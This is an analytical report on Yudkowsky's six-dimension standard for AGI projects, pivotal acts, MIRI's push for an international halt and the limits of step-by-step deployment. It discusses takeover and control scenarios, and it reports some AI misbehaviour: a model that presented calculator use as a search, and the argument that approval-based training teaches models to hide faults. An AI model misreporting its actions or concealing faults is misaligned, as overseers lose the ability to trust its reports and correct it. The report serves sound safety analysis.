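# Arguments that AI labs need not meet demanding standards of operational adequacy

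## What does an adequate AI project have to do, and which replies call the standard unnecessary?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Some definitions are stricter. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) reserves the term for AI that matches or exceeds humans in all cognitive areas. A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable AI models of its time, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, including when the system is more capable than they are.

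Operational adequacy is a standard for the organization that builds the AI. It concerns who commands the project, what the staff keep secret, how well they guard it, and whether the people in charge understand what could go wrong. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, wrote the standard down in November 2017. An AI researcher had asked him what a "good project" would look like, meaning one that someone who wanted to serve the common good could join. Yudkowsky believed there were none. MIRI staff tried for years to revise his answer to their satisfaction, gave up, and published it nearly unedited on 30 May 2022 as *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*. Rob Bensinger, the colleague who posted it, added in the comments that no AGI project he knew of was anywhere near adequate on all six dimensions.

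### The six dimensions

The researcher had also asked what minimal, adequate and good performance would be. Yudkowsky preferred to distinguish only between adequate and inadequate, but he provided a scale that runs from "token" through "improving" to "adequate", and in some cases beyond.

The first item on Yudkowsky's list is trustworthy command, which concerns the people with legal and practical control of the project, including any running AGI. A project reaches the token level if these people don't oppose the very idea of aligning AGI. Yudkowsky doubted that OpenAI reached even this level, because Elon Musk, then on its board, had apparently wanted in December 2015 to open-source superhumanly capable AI. If Musk could sway a majority of the board, OpenAI fell below the token level. (Musk left the board in February 2018.) In an adequate project, every board member understands how hard and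 dangerous alignment is. The board also doesn't object if the technical leaders keep a way to erase the disks in case the board suddenly decides to give the AI away.

Research closure is a project's ability to keep its ideas, code and results from spreading to outsiders. At the token level, a researcher can get away with not publishing a discovery, at moderate personal sacrifice. Somebody will still object that another group will publish something similar in six months anyway. At the adequate level, everyone agrees with the secrecy, and only people who need the information for their work have it.

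Besides limiting what its staff give away (closure), a project has to stop others from stealing its work (operational security). Token security requires only that random people cannot wander through the building. The next grade requires that "your little brother" cannot steal the code. Adequate security means that a major government could not quietly steal it without a special effort. Yudkowsky had in mind measures such as government-style clearance screening, cleared guards in the server room, and machines with no connection to outside networks instead of rented space in Amazon's cloud.

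The token level of common good commitment is easy to reach, but the higher levels are much harder. A project reaches the token level if its members do not talk openly about how great it would be to have themselves as dictators, and if it does not answer directly to Trump or Putin. The adequate level requires an explicit long-run commitment to something like "coherent extrapolated volition", Yudkowsky's name for what humanity would want if it knew more and thought more clearly. It also requires short-run restraint, so that the people in command do not carry out every idea that seems good to them. Yudkowsky wrote that if Google or Facebook had consistently thought this way, they would have worried much earlier about what social media does to people's thinking.

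Yudkowsky called alignment mindset "the real killer". In a token project, a few people in command vaguely grasp that an AI does not automatically do what the boss wants, and the project has hired someone who at least pretends to do technical work on the problem. In an adequate project, everyone expects alignment to be extremely hard. The technical lead has already invented new, deep alignment measures and has nearly unlimited influence over the organization. The staff write down the assumptions on which safety depends and keep checking them. They also aim for the weakest AGI that would do the job. It is also hard to say who could recognize such a technical lead. Yudkowsky's answer was largely himself and a colleague, which has not helped the standard's reputation.

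The last dimension is resources, meaning money, computing power, researchers and unshared insights. OpenAI in 2017 had enough for the token grade because it was a credible place for philanthropists to send funds. An adequate project can get things done two years before anyone else, and it is not obvious that competitors could catch up if they tried. Yudkowsky thought DeepMind was the obvious candidate. His opening summary gives a lower figure, a lead of one year or more over less cautious projects, and he does not explain the difference.

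A high score on one dimension does not make up for a low score on another. Yudkowsky argued that when two projects merge, the result gets the lower grade. If a lab with strict screening merges with one that has ordinary confidentiality agreements, the combined lab employs unscreened people. Having to score well on every dimension makes the standard far harder to meet than any one of its parts, which explains why so many people who replied try to move some of the burden elsewhere.

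### The dangerous year

Most companies would find these demands absurd, and they would be right about most products. Yudkowsky derived the demands from the scenario he considered most likely. In it, a project builds an AGI, but for at least a year its staff cannot align the system well enough to use it to prevent anyone else from destroying the world soon afterwards. During that year, anyone who has the code can remove the safety measures, trade transparency for capability, run the system at full power and immediately destroy the world.

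The lead times follow from this gap. The project has a chance only if it stays ahead of its nearest competitor for longer than it needs to get from a dangerous AI to one it can safely use to stop others. If that takes at least a year, a one-year lead leaves no slack, while a two-year lead leaves room for some bad luck.

A leak makes *L* collapse. Yudkowsky held that if the code reaches the wider world, the world ends automatically. If it reaches only a few intelligence agencies or commercial spies, catastrophe is still extremely likely, because at least one government will misjudge the danger and each will fear the others. Even a leak of ideas could be fatal. He guessed that a rival who learned the key ideas and architectural lessons could build an unalignable AGI with a tenth of the labor, and in less time. If calendar time shrank in the same proportion, which he did not claim, two years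 of remaining work would take about ten weeks.

Yudkowsky told the story again in September 2021, in a conversation published as *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*. This time he put the nearest competitor three months to two years behind. He imagined Chinese, Russian and French spies each stealing a copy of the system. China and Russia sensibly leave it alone, but France gives it to three French corporations. He also argued that secrecy had to start before AGI was in sight, because by then nearly all the prerequisites would be public. A second group would need perhaps three more months, and even if the first three groups held back, a fourth would not. He didn't trust a whole company to keep a secret either, since some of its 150 people would eventually talk to outsiders over a beer.

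The thresholds for command and common good rest on a different argument. Yudkowsky expected the first usable AGI to be a limited system that carries out set tasks under constant supervision, far too weak to defend anyone against a superintelligence. Its operators would therefore have to prevent everyone else from building a superintelligence, and would then hold a veto over every later use of such technology, including any attempt to enhance human intelligence. No one could overrule them if they had bad values or poor judgment.

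The year, the two years and the tenth are his estimates from 2017, and he offered no calculation for them. A critic who rejects the scenario has no reason to accept these thresholds. Rejecting only a number is a weaker objection. If the dangerous period lasted four months instead of twelve, for example, a project would need a shorter lead, but theft during those months would matter just as much.

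### Where the standard sits in MIRI's reasoning

The phrase "operationally adequate" appeared in MIRI's December 2017 fundraising post before the document itself was public (MIRI, 2017). In the post, MIRI reasoned backwards from a good long-run outcome. Humanity must think carefully about what such an outcome would be, so it first needs a stable period in which to think without a deadline. That period can begin only after the "acute risk period", during which somebody may destroy the world as soon as they learn how to build AGI. MIRI expected that ending the acute risk period would take some new technology, and that the most likely way to get it soon enough was to have a limited AGI do the science and engineering. It concluded that somebody must build an aligned AGI with the minimum necessary capabilities.

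That step depends on two conditions. An operationally adequate project must be far enough ahead of its rivals to spend substantial time on safety, and its developers must understand how their system solves problems in enough detail to state and check every assumption. The last link in MIRI's chain of reasoning, and the only one its own research addressed, was to steer the field early towards designs that people can understand. MIRI believed that no existing project met all the conditions for adequacy.

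A middle step in this chain is what Yudkowsky and his colleagues call a pivotal act, a single action that uses advanced AI to stop anyone else from building AI that destroys the world. People disagree about whether the standard makes sense without a pivotal act.

Readers soon misunderstood the chain. In *Two clarifications about "Strategic Background"*, Bensinger explained that it described what MIRI would be least surprised to see, given that things turned out well, and was not MIRI's plan. He added that "minimal" did not refer to the effort put into safety, which was to be as great as possible. The first correction matters for what follows because MIRI was claiming only that the most likely path to success includes an adequate project, not that every path does. It mentioned other paths that were less probable but worth some of the world's resources. Yudkowsky's document states more bluntly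 that a good project "needs" all six. Critics can refute the stronger claim by showing that another path exists, but to refute the weaker one they must also show that their path is at least as likely to work.

### The replies

Some critics call the standard unnecessary. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, rejected the premise that one project must stop all the others. In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022), he argued that a lab can demonstrate surprising capabilities to influential outsiders, who then help regulate the technology. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, he proposed that many acts by many institutions could together achieve the same result as a single pivotal act. Paul Christiano agreed in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), writing that the search for single pivotal acts leads to "unrealistic pictures of what AI labs should do". His dissent carries some weight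 because Yudkowsky had named him in 2017 as the only other person attempting alignment work of the necessary depth.

One reply denies that developers must get the decisive system right without practice, because they can deploy iteratively, releasing successively stronger models and learning from each. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) treats the first AGI as one point in a series, in which people make the next system safe by learning from the current one. OpenAI conceded that if AGI arrived as a sudden jump, people could only practice for that moment. According to Fortune (2025), Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, complained that the statement biases the company towards release unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger.

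Others doubt that the necessary insight must come from inside the project. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) says that wide access leads to more and better research, decentralizes power, and brings in new ideas from a broader set of people. The related reply from competition is that rivals do more than shorten the time available, because several labs can expose one another's faults and no single lab's mistake settles the outcome. The reply from regulation is that care need not come from within the lab. Governments and outside evaluators (bodies independent of the developer that test its models or examine its practices) could force a careless lab to behave as a careful one would.

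A second group of critics thinks the standard does harm. They oppose closure, arguing that secrecy prevents the corrections that safety depends on. CronoDAS, a commenter on Yudkowsky's document, observed that every additional person who understands a project can warn its members against doing something stupid. The critics also object to centralization, disputing the premise that a long lead is safe in trustworthy hands. Christiano pointed out that a lab with enough power to halt all its rivals could also dictate a new world order, and that existing states would see it as a threat to their survival.

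According to the remaining two replies, nobody could comply with the standard. One is that a project may be unable to keep its secrets. Another commenter, Ofer, noted that even with excellent security, researchers can quit and take what they have learned to a competitor. The other is that no real organization could satisfy all six dimensions at once, so the standard cannot guide conduct.

Some of these replies conflict with each other. Wide access lets more people find faults, but it also gives rivals the ideas that closure is meant to keep from them. A regulator strong enough to stop every lab would itself concentrate power.

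### What a substitute would have to do

None of these authors says how good a replacement must be before a lab may do without the original. The test used from here on has four conditions and is this report's own, not Yudkowsky's or his critics'.

A substitute for the six dimensions must detect the failures they are meant to catch, such as stolen code, a board that orders a reckless release, or a system that behaves well only while it is weak. An outside body that finds offensive answers in a chatbot may do useful work, but that work doesn't replace checks for these failures.

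In Yudkowsky's scenario, an adequate project must get warning of a problem before anyone runs the system at full power. An inquiry that finds the cause of an accident two years later can help only if there is a next product to improve.

A safeguard can make a lab's own adequacy unnecessary only if it is independent of the lab, because a check that relies on the lab's judgment fails when that judgment fails. A safety team whose budget the chief executive sets may do excellent work, but that work counts towards the lab's own adequacy, so it does not show that the lab could safely be inadequate.

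Somebody must also have the power to act on what the check reveals, whether by halting training, withdrawing a model or forbidding its use inside the company. One body can find the fault and another can stop the lab, as long as information passes between them quickly enough.

A safeguard can meet some of the conditions and miss another. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model built for long tasks exposed failures that earlier tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests and monitoring, and then restored limited use. The failures came to light before public release, and the company had the power to intervene and used it. But OpenAI itself found the failures, judged them and decided to pause access.

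## Does the standard matter only if one project must stop all the others?

Much of Yudkowsky's standard is there to get one project through a dangerous year and leave it strong enough to stop everyone else. If no project has to do that, some of the six demands lose their purpose. In 2022 Critch laid out the argument for a pivotal act in order to attack it. His version has three steps:

1. AGI could cause human extinction unless its developers take extreme care to align it with human values.
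2. If the first group to build AGI makes it safe but allows other projects to continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe AGI that kills everyone.
3. Therefore the first group, once it trusts its AGI enough to give it instructions, should use it to destroy the other groups' hardware, for example with nanotechnology that attacks their chips or drones that carry small electromagnetic pulse devices.

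Critch accepted step 1, and he accepted step 2 after changing "the group allows" to "the world allows", but he denied that step 3 follows. Steps 1 and 2 don't require the builder of the AGI to be the one who stops the others. A lab can demonstrate its earlier systems to influential outsiders and win their help with regulation before anyone has an AGI.

He thought humanity should develop ways to destroy hardware in an emergency, such as an AGI leaking onto the internet or a state building one unsafely. He objected to AGI developers planning the use of force, not to force as such.

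Critch also argued that the plan does damage long before anyone carries it out. A lab that means to sabotage its rivals has to hire people who can accept being hostile to the rest of the world, and other institutions will not want to work with it. As the staff grows, they stop trusting one another, especially when a new colleague voices an outsider's opinion. Rivals hear about the plan from people who have left the lab. They then fear for their property and physical safety, and race harder. If the lab does get a powerful system, its staff will feel pressure to use it before anyone can stop them.

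These are predictions. Critch was relieved that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did not seem to hold the pivotal-act view, but this left him with no case to test them on. One prediction still poses a problem for Yudkowsky's standard. Critch asked readers to imagine a chief executive who employs people willing to attack other companies for the greater good, and who must wonder whether one of them will leave with a thumb drive and attack the executive's own company. An adequate project would have reason to screen out such people, but it would need them to carry out a pivotal act.

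In his follow-up essay, Critch kept the same goal but proposed a different method. His example was an "AI immune system" consisting of a far more secure internet and a network of electromagnetic pulse emitters that shut down any equipment that seems to be running a rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it all, and a pivotal process if several states and companies each designed, built or installed a part. Critch thought the process was safer because it changes the world piece by piece, and easier because it doesn't keep alarming people. He did not predict that humanity would manage it.

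### Acting alone or persuading governments

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, answered with the precedent of gain-of-function research, which gives viruses dangerous new abilities in order to study them. There are plenty of ideas for regulating this research, and scientists have demonstrated frightening results, yet the world has not banned it. Wentworth did not think the analogy was close, but the differences he listed all make AI harder to regulate. People know what a plague looks like, while the central problems in AI are hard to notice, and a giant industry stands to profit from AI but not from dangerous viruses.

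Critch replied that Wentworth was judging the act apart from the intentions that lead up to it, and that no project could prepare for such an act without spreading fear. Wentworth said he saw the point, but that it did not settle which aim would reduce the chance of extinction more, because Critch had listed the drawbacks of planning to act alone without comparing them with the difficulty of getting all the major governments to act together. He thought a project that aims to act alone is "multiple orders of magnitude" more likely to succeed, even after everyone else has reacted to its plans.

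Wentworth was right that the comparison is missing, and Critch's follow-up does not supply it. But Wentworth offered no calculation either, and his claim is stronger than it may look. Two orders of magnitude is a factor of a hundred, so if governments had a 1% chance of success, the lone project would have to be certain to succeed. He must therefore have put governments' chances below 1%.

Gain-of-function research is also only one precedent. Another commenter suggested that states might respond differently to a convincing demonstration that AI could overthrow a government, because viruses mostly threaten individuals. Someone replied that COVID-19 had put both the United States and China under political and economic strain.

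Several commenters doubted that a lone project could succeed without ruling the world. If a team melted every advanced chip, every government would regard it as an enemy, and the factories could be rebuilt. To make the act last, the team would need an AI that could defeat every military, and would then have to become the government or control the existing ones. One commenter thought an AI that could do all this safely would be barely easier to build than a fully aligned one, so there would be little point in starting with a limited system. A defender of pivotal acts agreed that melting the chips would not be enough and suggested, though not as realistic plans, AI-driven propaganda or hardy nanomachines that keep destroying chips. The commenter replied that propaganda on that scale is also world government, and that people would find ways to build chips the nanomachines did not recognize.

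Yudkowsky raised the same objection against Critch's own proposal. He asked who would run the network of pulse emitters, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what they would do to countries that refused. He wrote that he had talked about burning all the chips "to be frank about these things being scary". His objection seems fair, because any arrangement that reliably stops every unsafe project needs somebody to watch and somebody to use force. Critch's proposal differs in a real way by giving the job to states and existing institutions instead of a company that has just built an AGI, but they would still hold that power.

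### The six dimensions without a pivotal act

If no lab plans a pivotal act, labs still need an alignment mindset and security against theft. They have less need for a long lead, strict closure and a single trusted command, but still some, because giving up the plan does nothing to stop a lab's rivals. Governments might restrain all the labs, as Critch hoped, but it's also possible that nobody will.

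The demand for resources shrinks the most. A lab that only has to convince some ministers of the danger doesn't need a two-year lead. Being near the frontier is enough, and several labs could share the work. But governments can easily take more than a year to pass rules and enforce them, so somebody has to produce the convincing demonstration early enough for the rules to be in force before a careless lab gets to AGI. There may be enough time if a fairly weak system is convincing, but if only something close to AGI will do, the leading lab needs as long a lead as before to give governments time to act.

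If a lab doesn't plan to stop other projects, the requirement to keep its research closed loosens, but less than one might expect. Protecting its lead matters less, but a leak of ideas is just as dangerous. A leak may be worse under a regulator, because a method that is cheap to run makes a secret project easier to hide. The lab can give up secrecy towards governments and outside evaluators, who need to see what a system can do and can learn much of that without learning how to build one.

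A lab that doesn't plan to stop the others still needs full security against theft. A stolen AGI with its safety measures removed is equally dangerous whether its makers meant to melt their rivals' chips or to sell subscriptions. If Critch is right about fear, a lab that threatens nobody may be a less urgent target, but spies would still want its AGI.

The need for trustworthy command depends only partly on whether one project must stop the others. A lab that will never control anyone else's AI does not need leaders who are fit to do so. But Yudkowsky's grades for command mostly concern the more modest requirement that the board understand the danger and not suddenly give the AI away. That requirement still matters because one reckless order from the top can cause a catastrophe. A lab could manage with a worse board only if somebody outside could overrule it in time.

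The demand for common good commitment depends most directly on a single project whose operators hold the veto. But Yudkowsky also considered a milder scenario, in which many parties have AGI under very tight monitoring, and concluded that it too has a central veto, because whoever does the monitoring must be able to stop anyone. If so, a pivotal process shifts the demand from the lab to the treaty body or group of states in charge of the monitoring, and it is hard to imagine anyone screening its members for commitment to the common good. The lab still has the short-run duty not to destroy humanity through its own actions.

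A lab that plans no pivotal act still needs an alignment mindset, and that requirement could become harder to satisfy. Anyone who builds AGI has to align it, but a pivotal act limited what the AGI had to do. The AGI that MIRI described in 2017 had only a few tasks to carry out, and MIRI expected additional capabilities to make alignment substantially harder. A company that sells AGI for all purposes has no such limit. On the other hand, a lab with no pivotal act to perform can stop at a system weak enough to be safe for that reason alone. Yudkowsky argued in 2022 that no AI that weak could prevent others from building AGI, so a project that wants to stop its rivals has to build a more dangerous one.

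If a pivotal act works, only one project ever has to be adequate, which is a large advantage that its critics rarely mention. Without one, every lab that can build AGI must either be adequate or have an overseer who can make it stop.

### How much depends on society

Critics who put their hopes in regulation tend to think that MIRI is too pessimistic about people. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook who has funded work on AI safety, described MIRI's argument as almost more about sociology than computer science, citing its claims that people react too late, won't give up rewards to reduce a risk, and don't coordinate. He suggested that the argument strikes people as overconfident because sociology is hard to predict. Stefan Schubert, a researcher, objected by contrast that Bensinger gave society too little attention. Nine of the ten reasons Bensinger listed for expecting catastrophe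 concerned AI systems, and only one concerned society's response, which Schubert thought could decide the outcome.

Bensinger answered both in *AGI ruin mostly rests on strong claims about alignment and deployment* (2023). He agreed that the deployment problem (how to use the first AGI, and deal with everyone else's, without a catastrophe) is partly social. For example, people who disagree about how readily Larry Page or Mark Zuckerberg would endanger the world might also disagree about whether a good project has eight months or twelve to carry out its pivotal act. But he called the social claims he needed "quite weak". One was that if fifty large AI companies could use dangerous AGI, at least one would.

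Simple arithmetic shows why he thought this was very likely. If each of the fifty has a 5% chance of going ahead, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. Even at 2% each, it is about 64%. These percentages are illustrative, but a critic would have to believe that companies are very reliable to conclude that the overall risk is low. The calculation is weakest in assuming that the companies decide independently. A law that binds all fifty changes their behavior together, and this is what Critch wanted outsiders to provide. So Bensinger's claim is weak only as long as nobody restrains the whole group.

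He also argued that if people panicked and banned things, they might delay superintelligence by five years, or, amazingly, even twenty. But if it then came in 2055 instead of 2035, he would still expect a catastrophe, because somebody would still have to align it and use it well. On this view a ban postpones the need for an adequate project, and removes it only if people use the time to learn something that makes alignment much easier, or if the ban never ends.

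Schubert replied that if doom depends on how society responds, and nobody knows how it will respond, then nobody should be very sure of doom. Bensinger accepted the tension and called this uncertainty one of the largest reasons he still had any hope. But he thought a response that prevented doom would have to be so far outside anything civilization had done before that he could bet against it without knowing the details.

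Yudkowsky's position was similar, and it shows how hard it is to separate the two kinds of claim. In the 2021 *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, he was asked whether his grim outlook came from technical or social difficulties. He said technical, because even a handful of major governments could not prevent somebody else from building AGI soon afterwards unless they were willing to start nuclear wars over it. But that reason concerns what governments can enforce and how far they would go, and within two years he was asking them to stop others from building AGI.

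### MIRI's turn to an international halt

In late 2020 Nate Soares, who then led MIRI, wrote that the research program it had begun in 2017 had "largely failed". In its January 2024 strategy update, MIRI (2024) said that until recently it had placed much more hope in solutions that relied on aligned AI, despite the lack of progress. Since 2023 its first objective had instead been an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than people. If there was not enough political will for that, it wanted governments to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to shut down a dangerous project or the whole field later.

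This reverses a judgment in Yudkowsky's 2017 document. There, a project earned the "excellent" grade for command if no local authority could interfere with it, for example because a government such as Iceland's had suddenly understood the danger and offered it protection. Yudkowsky thought that trying to arrange such protection would probably make things worse.

MIRI said it made the change because its hopes for a technical solution had fallen and the public was more receptive than it had expected. After ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out, politicians began to discuss extinction. At a US Senate forum in 2023, Chuck Schumer, the majority leader, opened by asking the guests for their probability of doom. This is some evidence for Critch's mechanism, since surprising capabilities did make influential outsiders pay attention. It doesn't answer Wentworth, because he had asked for a ban and these were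 only discussions.

On Wentworth's comparison, however, MIRI now favored governments. Policy work seemed very unlikely to save the world, but every other plan MIRI knew of seemed even less likely to. MIRI thought the lone project had become less promising because nobody knew how to align its AI, and did not argue that Critch had been right about the harm that intentions do.

Lisa Thiergart of MIRI disagreed with the new emphasis. In a note to the update, she wrote that she expected more from influencing decision makers at the labs, and from a research consensus on the risks, than from substantial regulation in the next one to three years. If she is right, more would depend on how the labs conduct themselves.

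MIRI has since become more definite, stating in its communications strategy (2024) that nothing less than a worldwide shutdown of frontier AI development would prevent disaster. *Summary AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a May 2025 paper by its governance team, described four paths the world might take and found that only one, an off switch and a halt, avoided catastrophe. Another path, a US national project that races to superintelligence and takes control of the technology, is about as close as current politics comes to the single leading project of 2017. The team then drafted a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues), which proposes to halt dangerous advances while people keep access to today's safe AI applications.

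It is still unclear whether governments will sign anything of this kind. On its updates page in late 2026, MIRI pointed to calls for a possible slowdown from AI chief executives and more than a thousand employees. It had also compiled statements by Chinese officials and prominent figures as evidence that China was willing to engage. People had much less evidence of this sort in 2022, though governments can easily express interest without acting on it.

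Refuting the case for a pivotal act therefore refutes a plan that MIRI no longer puts first, and would not lead MIRI to ask less of the labs. MIRI (2026) holds that catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone, anywhere builds superhuman AI with present methods. In the 2024 update, Soares and Yudkowsky thought that humanity should not attempt technical alignment at its current level of ability, and should first find ways to make people smarter. On that view, even a project that met the 2017 standard on all six dimensions should not go ahead.

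MIRI wanted the halt to last until people understood these systems far better and could keep them away from malicious or careless actors. These conditions resemble two of the old demands, alignment mindset and security against theft, except that governments now have to judge whether anyone has met them. MIRI admitted that regulators might find it difficult to tell when they had been met.

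## Can releasing models step by step replace getting them right in advance?

MIRI wants people to understand advanced AI far better before anyone builds it. OpenAI has argued since 2022 that much of this understanding comes only from putting models into use. If OpenAI is right, a lab needs less of the foresight that Yudkowsky demanded under "alignment mindset". It can release a model, learn which assumptions were wrong, and do better with the next one. Most of the standard would still apply, since a good record with one chatbot doesn't prevent a spy from copying its successor.

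### OpenAI's case for learning from use

In June 2020 OpenAI began giving outside developers access to its language model GPT-3, and it described the results in *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (Brundage et al., 2022). OpenAI had worried a great deal about political disinformation. Earlier propagandists had written long texts by hand, so it capped the length of the model's output. A pilot showed that such caps had little effect on how often users broke the rules, and OpenAI came to suspect that short posts promoting misleading stories were the greater risk. It also stopped hundreds of people and groups from misusing GPT-3, often for purposes it had not foreseen or had expected to be rare, such as advertising dubious medical products and acting out racist fantasies. Academic tests had given little warning of this. Some, for example, used multiple-choice questions, while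 customers wanted free text.

In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI based a strategy on this experience. It hoped that deploying weaker systems first would minimize "one shot to get it right" scenarios and give governments and the public time to adapt while the stakes were fairly low. It also said it would change its plans significantly if the balance between the benefits and dangers of release shifted.

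In its 2025 statement, OpenAI said it now expected AI to progress continuously, and that in this case "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". It had previously expected AGI to arrive in a sudden jump, which a lab would prepare for by treating weak systems as if they were dangerous. OpenAI still called the lessons of earlier models "useful but not definitive" for later ones.

By July 2026, after a long-running model had misbehaved in internal use, OpenAI was making a more careful version of this claim. It argued that no fixed set of tests can reveal every behavior in advance, so a lab should begin with limited access, watch closely, and be able to pause or roll back.

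### Why testing misses rare failures

Suppose a model does something harmful once in a million conversations. If the conversations are independent, the chance of seeing the failure at least once in 10,000 tests is 1 − 0.999999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 1%. If the public then has 100 million conversations a day with the model, the failure will occur about 100 times a day, and probably within the first hour.

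If the lab finds no failures in those 10,000 tests, it can rule out only failures more common than about one in 3,300, with 95% confidence. A failure at that rate would occur about 30,000 times a day after release. The lab would need about three million tests to have a 95% chance of seeing the one-in-a-million failure at least once.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict such failures from small samples. Their version of the formula gives each query its own probability of producing the bad behavior, because much of the risk often comes from a few queries. For example, a model may refuse a question about making chlorine gas in all but one of a thousand attempts. The researchers estimated these small probabilities and extrapolated from the ten highest to the worst query they should expect in a much larger set. When they used 900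 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. The method works only if the test queries resemble the real ones and somebody already knows which behavior to look for.

OpenAI has also tried to make tests more like real use. For *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), it took past ChatGPT conversations, removed the old model's last reply and had the new model write another. Its estimates of how often 20 kinds of misbehavior would occur after release were typically off by a factor of 1.5. The full paper, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, also reports that the model used a web browser as a calculator, while presenting this as a search, 21 times as often as forecast. The researchers attributed this error mainly to differences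 between their replay and the live system, which engineers may be able to fix.

This work supports OpenAI's general argument, since a lab can replay conversations only if people have already used an earlier model. But the method is likely to miss very rare failures. OpenAI does not expect it to measure anything rarer than one in 200,000 messages, and a replay of a million conversations has only about a 10% chance of containing a failure that occurs once in ten million.

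### When one occurrence is too many

The same arithmetic counts against release when nobody can undo the harm. Suppose that one conversation in ten billion leads to an irreversible catastrophe. At 100 million conversations a day, a catastrophe would happen every hundred days on average, and the chance of getting through a year without one would be less than 3%. The rate would have to be about one in 3.6 trillion to keep the yearly risk at 1%. A lab would have to observe about three hundred years of conversations at the same volume, without a catastrophe, to establish with 95% confidence that the rate is that low.

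If a lab can discover a failure only when it happens, releasing the model to fewer people delays the catastrophe without giving any better warning.

Releasing models step by step could still work if near misses warn the lab before a catastrophe. If a thousand harmless failures with the same cause occur for every catastrophe, the chance that the catastrophe comes first is only about one in a thousand. A lab that recognizes the first warning and stops is fairly safe. But if the model causes no trouble until it can cause a catastrophe, the lab gets no warning.

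Step-by-step release can replace foresight, then, only if somebody can see the failures and the world can recover from them while the lab works on a repair. A model that fails 100 times a day at full release will fail 1,400 times during a two-week repair, or 14 times if the lab has released it to only 1% of its users. The lab must also have time to finish the repair before the next model arrives, and what it learns must apply to that model. Finally, the steps between models must be small enough that a milder form of any dangerous new behavior appears first.

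Society partly determines how much harm the world can recover from. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, which views AI as a "normal technology", argues for heavy investment in resilience, with defenses spread across society, because keeping dangerous AI out of the wrong hands relies on a single chokepoint. Such defenses are a good answer to many kinds of misuse, and gradual release can give people time to build them. But this approach doesn't help with a failure that disables the defenders too.

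A lab can also hold back the most dangerous functions. According to the Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power*, Anthropic did this in June 2026 with Fable 5, a public version of its Mythos model. When a user asks about a risky topic in a field such as cybersecurity or biology, an older model answers. This limits the harm, but Anthropic learns much less from public use about how the new model would behave on those topics.

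### GPT-2 and the size of the steps

OpenAI's release of GPT-2 has become part of the dispute over how gradual AI progress is. In February 2019 the company announced the model but withheld the full version, citing the danger of misuse. Many academics called the fear exaggerated. OpenAI released part of the model and then, months later, all of it. In its 2025 statement, the company described its caution as outsized and attributed it to having expected AI to advance in a sudden jump.

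Brundage, who had worked on the release, called this rewriting history. In posts quoted in Nolan (2025), *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*, he said that OpenAI had released the model incrementally and shared lessons at each step, which was entirely consistent with iterative deployment. He added that none of the caution had depended on expecting a sudden jump.

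On Brundage's account, iterative deployment includes holding a model back when nobody yet knows whether it is dangerous. If holding back GPT-2 was a mistake, the lesson is closer to releasing first and reacting to whatever goes wrong. In July 2026, OpenAI again recommended starting small and expanding access as it learned, which fits Brundage's account better. GPT-2 turned out to be harmless, but OpenAI couldn't have known this in February 2019, so the outcome doesn't settle whether holding it back was a mistake.

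Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* (2025) that iterative deployment is meant to test whether a model is harmless while the lab can still turn it off. Critics had demanded the whole of GPT-2 at once as an open model. A lab can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall weights that strangers have downloaded. Mowshowitz supported iterative deployment for current models, with proper precautions, but thought progress had already included several jumps, such as GPT-4 and OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1.

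Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Fortune that iterative deployment works best when a company releases models very often and changes little each time. He doubted that OpenAI could count on this, because some of its new systems might differ significantly from anything it had deployed before.

Some evidence suggests that recent steps have been small. Williams and colleagues had data from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. For many kinds of misbehavior, GPT-5.4 failed about as often as GPT-5.2. Assuming that nothing would change gave a better forecast than the replay for 9 of the 20 categories. But all four releases were versions of GPT-5, and the researchers cautioned against treating their results as evidence that the method would still work after a step change in capabilities.

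OpenAI did not expect the steps to stay small either. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, it warned that AI able to speed up its own development could change the world surprisingly quickly, and that even a slow transition would probably be fast in its final stages. The steps are therefore most likely to become large when a mistake would do the most harm.

### Failures that stay hidden

Engineers usually try a design, see what goes wrong and try again. Wentworth argued in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022) that if this loop works for AI, humanity probably survives, so people who want to reduce the risk of extinction should concentrate on the scenarios in which it fails. The argument doesn't show that these scenarios are likely. But even if the loop worked in nine scenarios out of ten, most of the danger would lie in the tenth, and a good record with ordinary products would not reveal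 which scenario we are in.

Apart from sudden jumps, Wentworth mainly worried that problems would go unnoticed. Suppose a lab trains a model by rewarding answers that people approve of. The training removes the faults people notice and may also teach the model to hide the rest. The lab then sees fewer failures with each release and concludes that the method is working.

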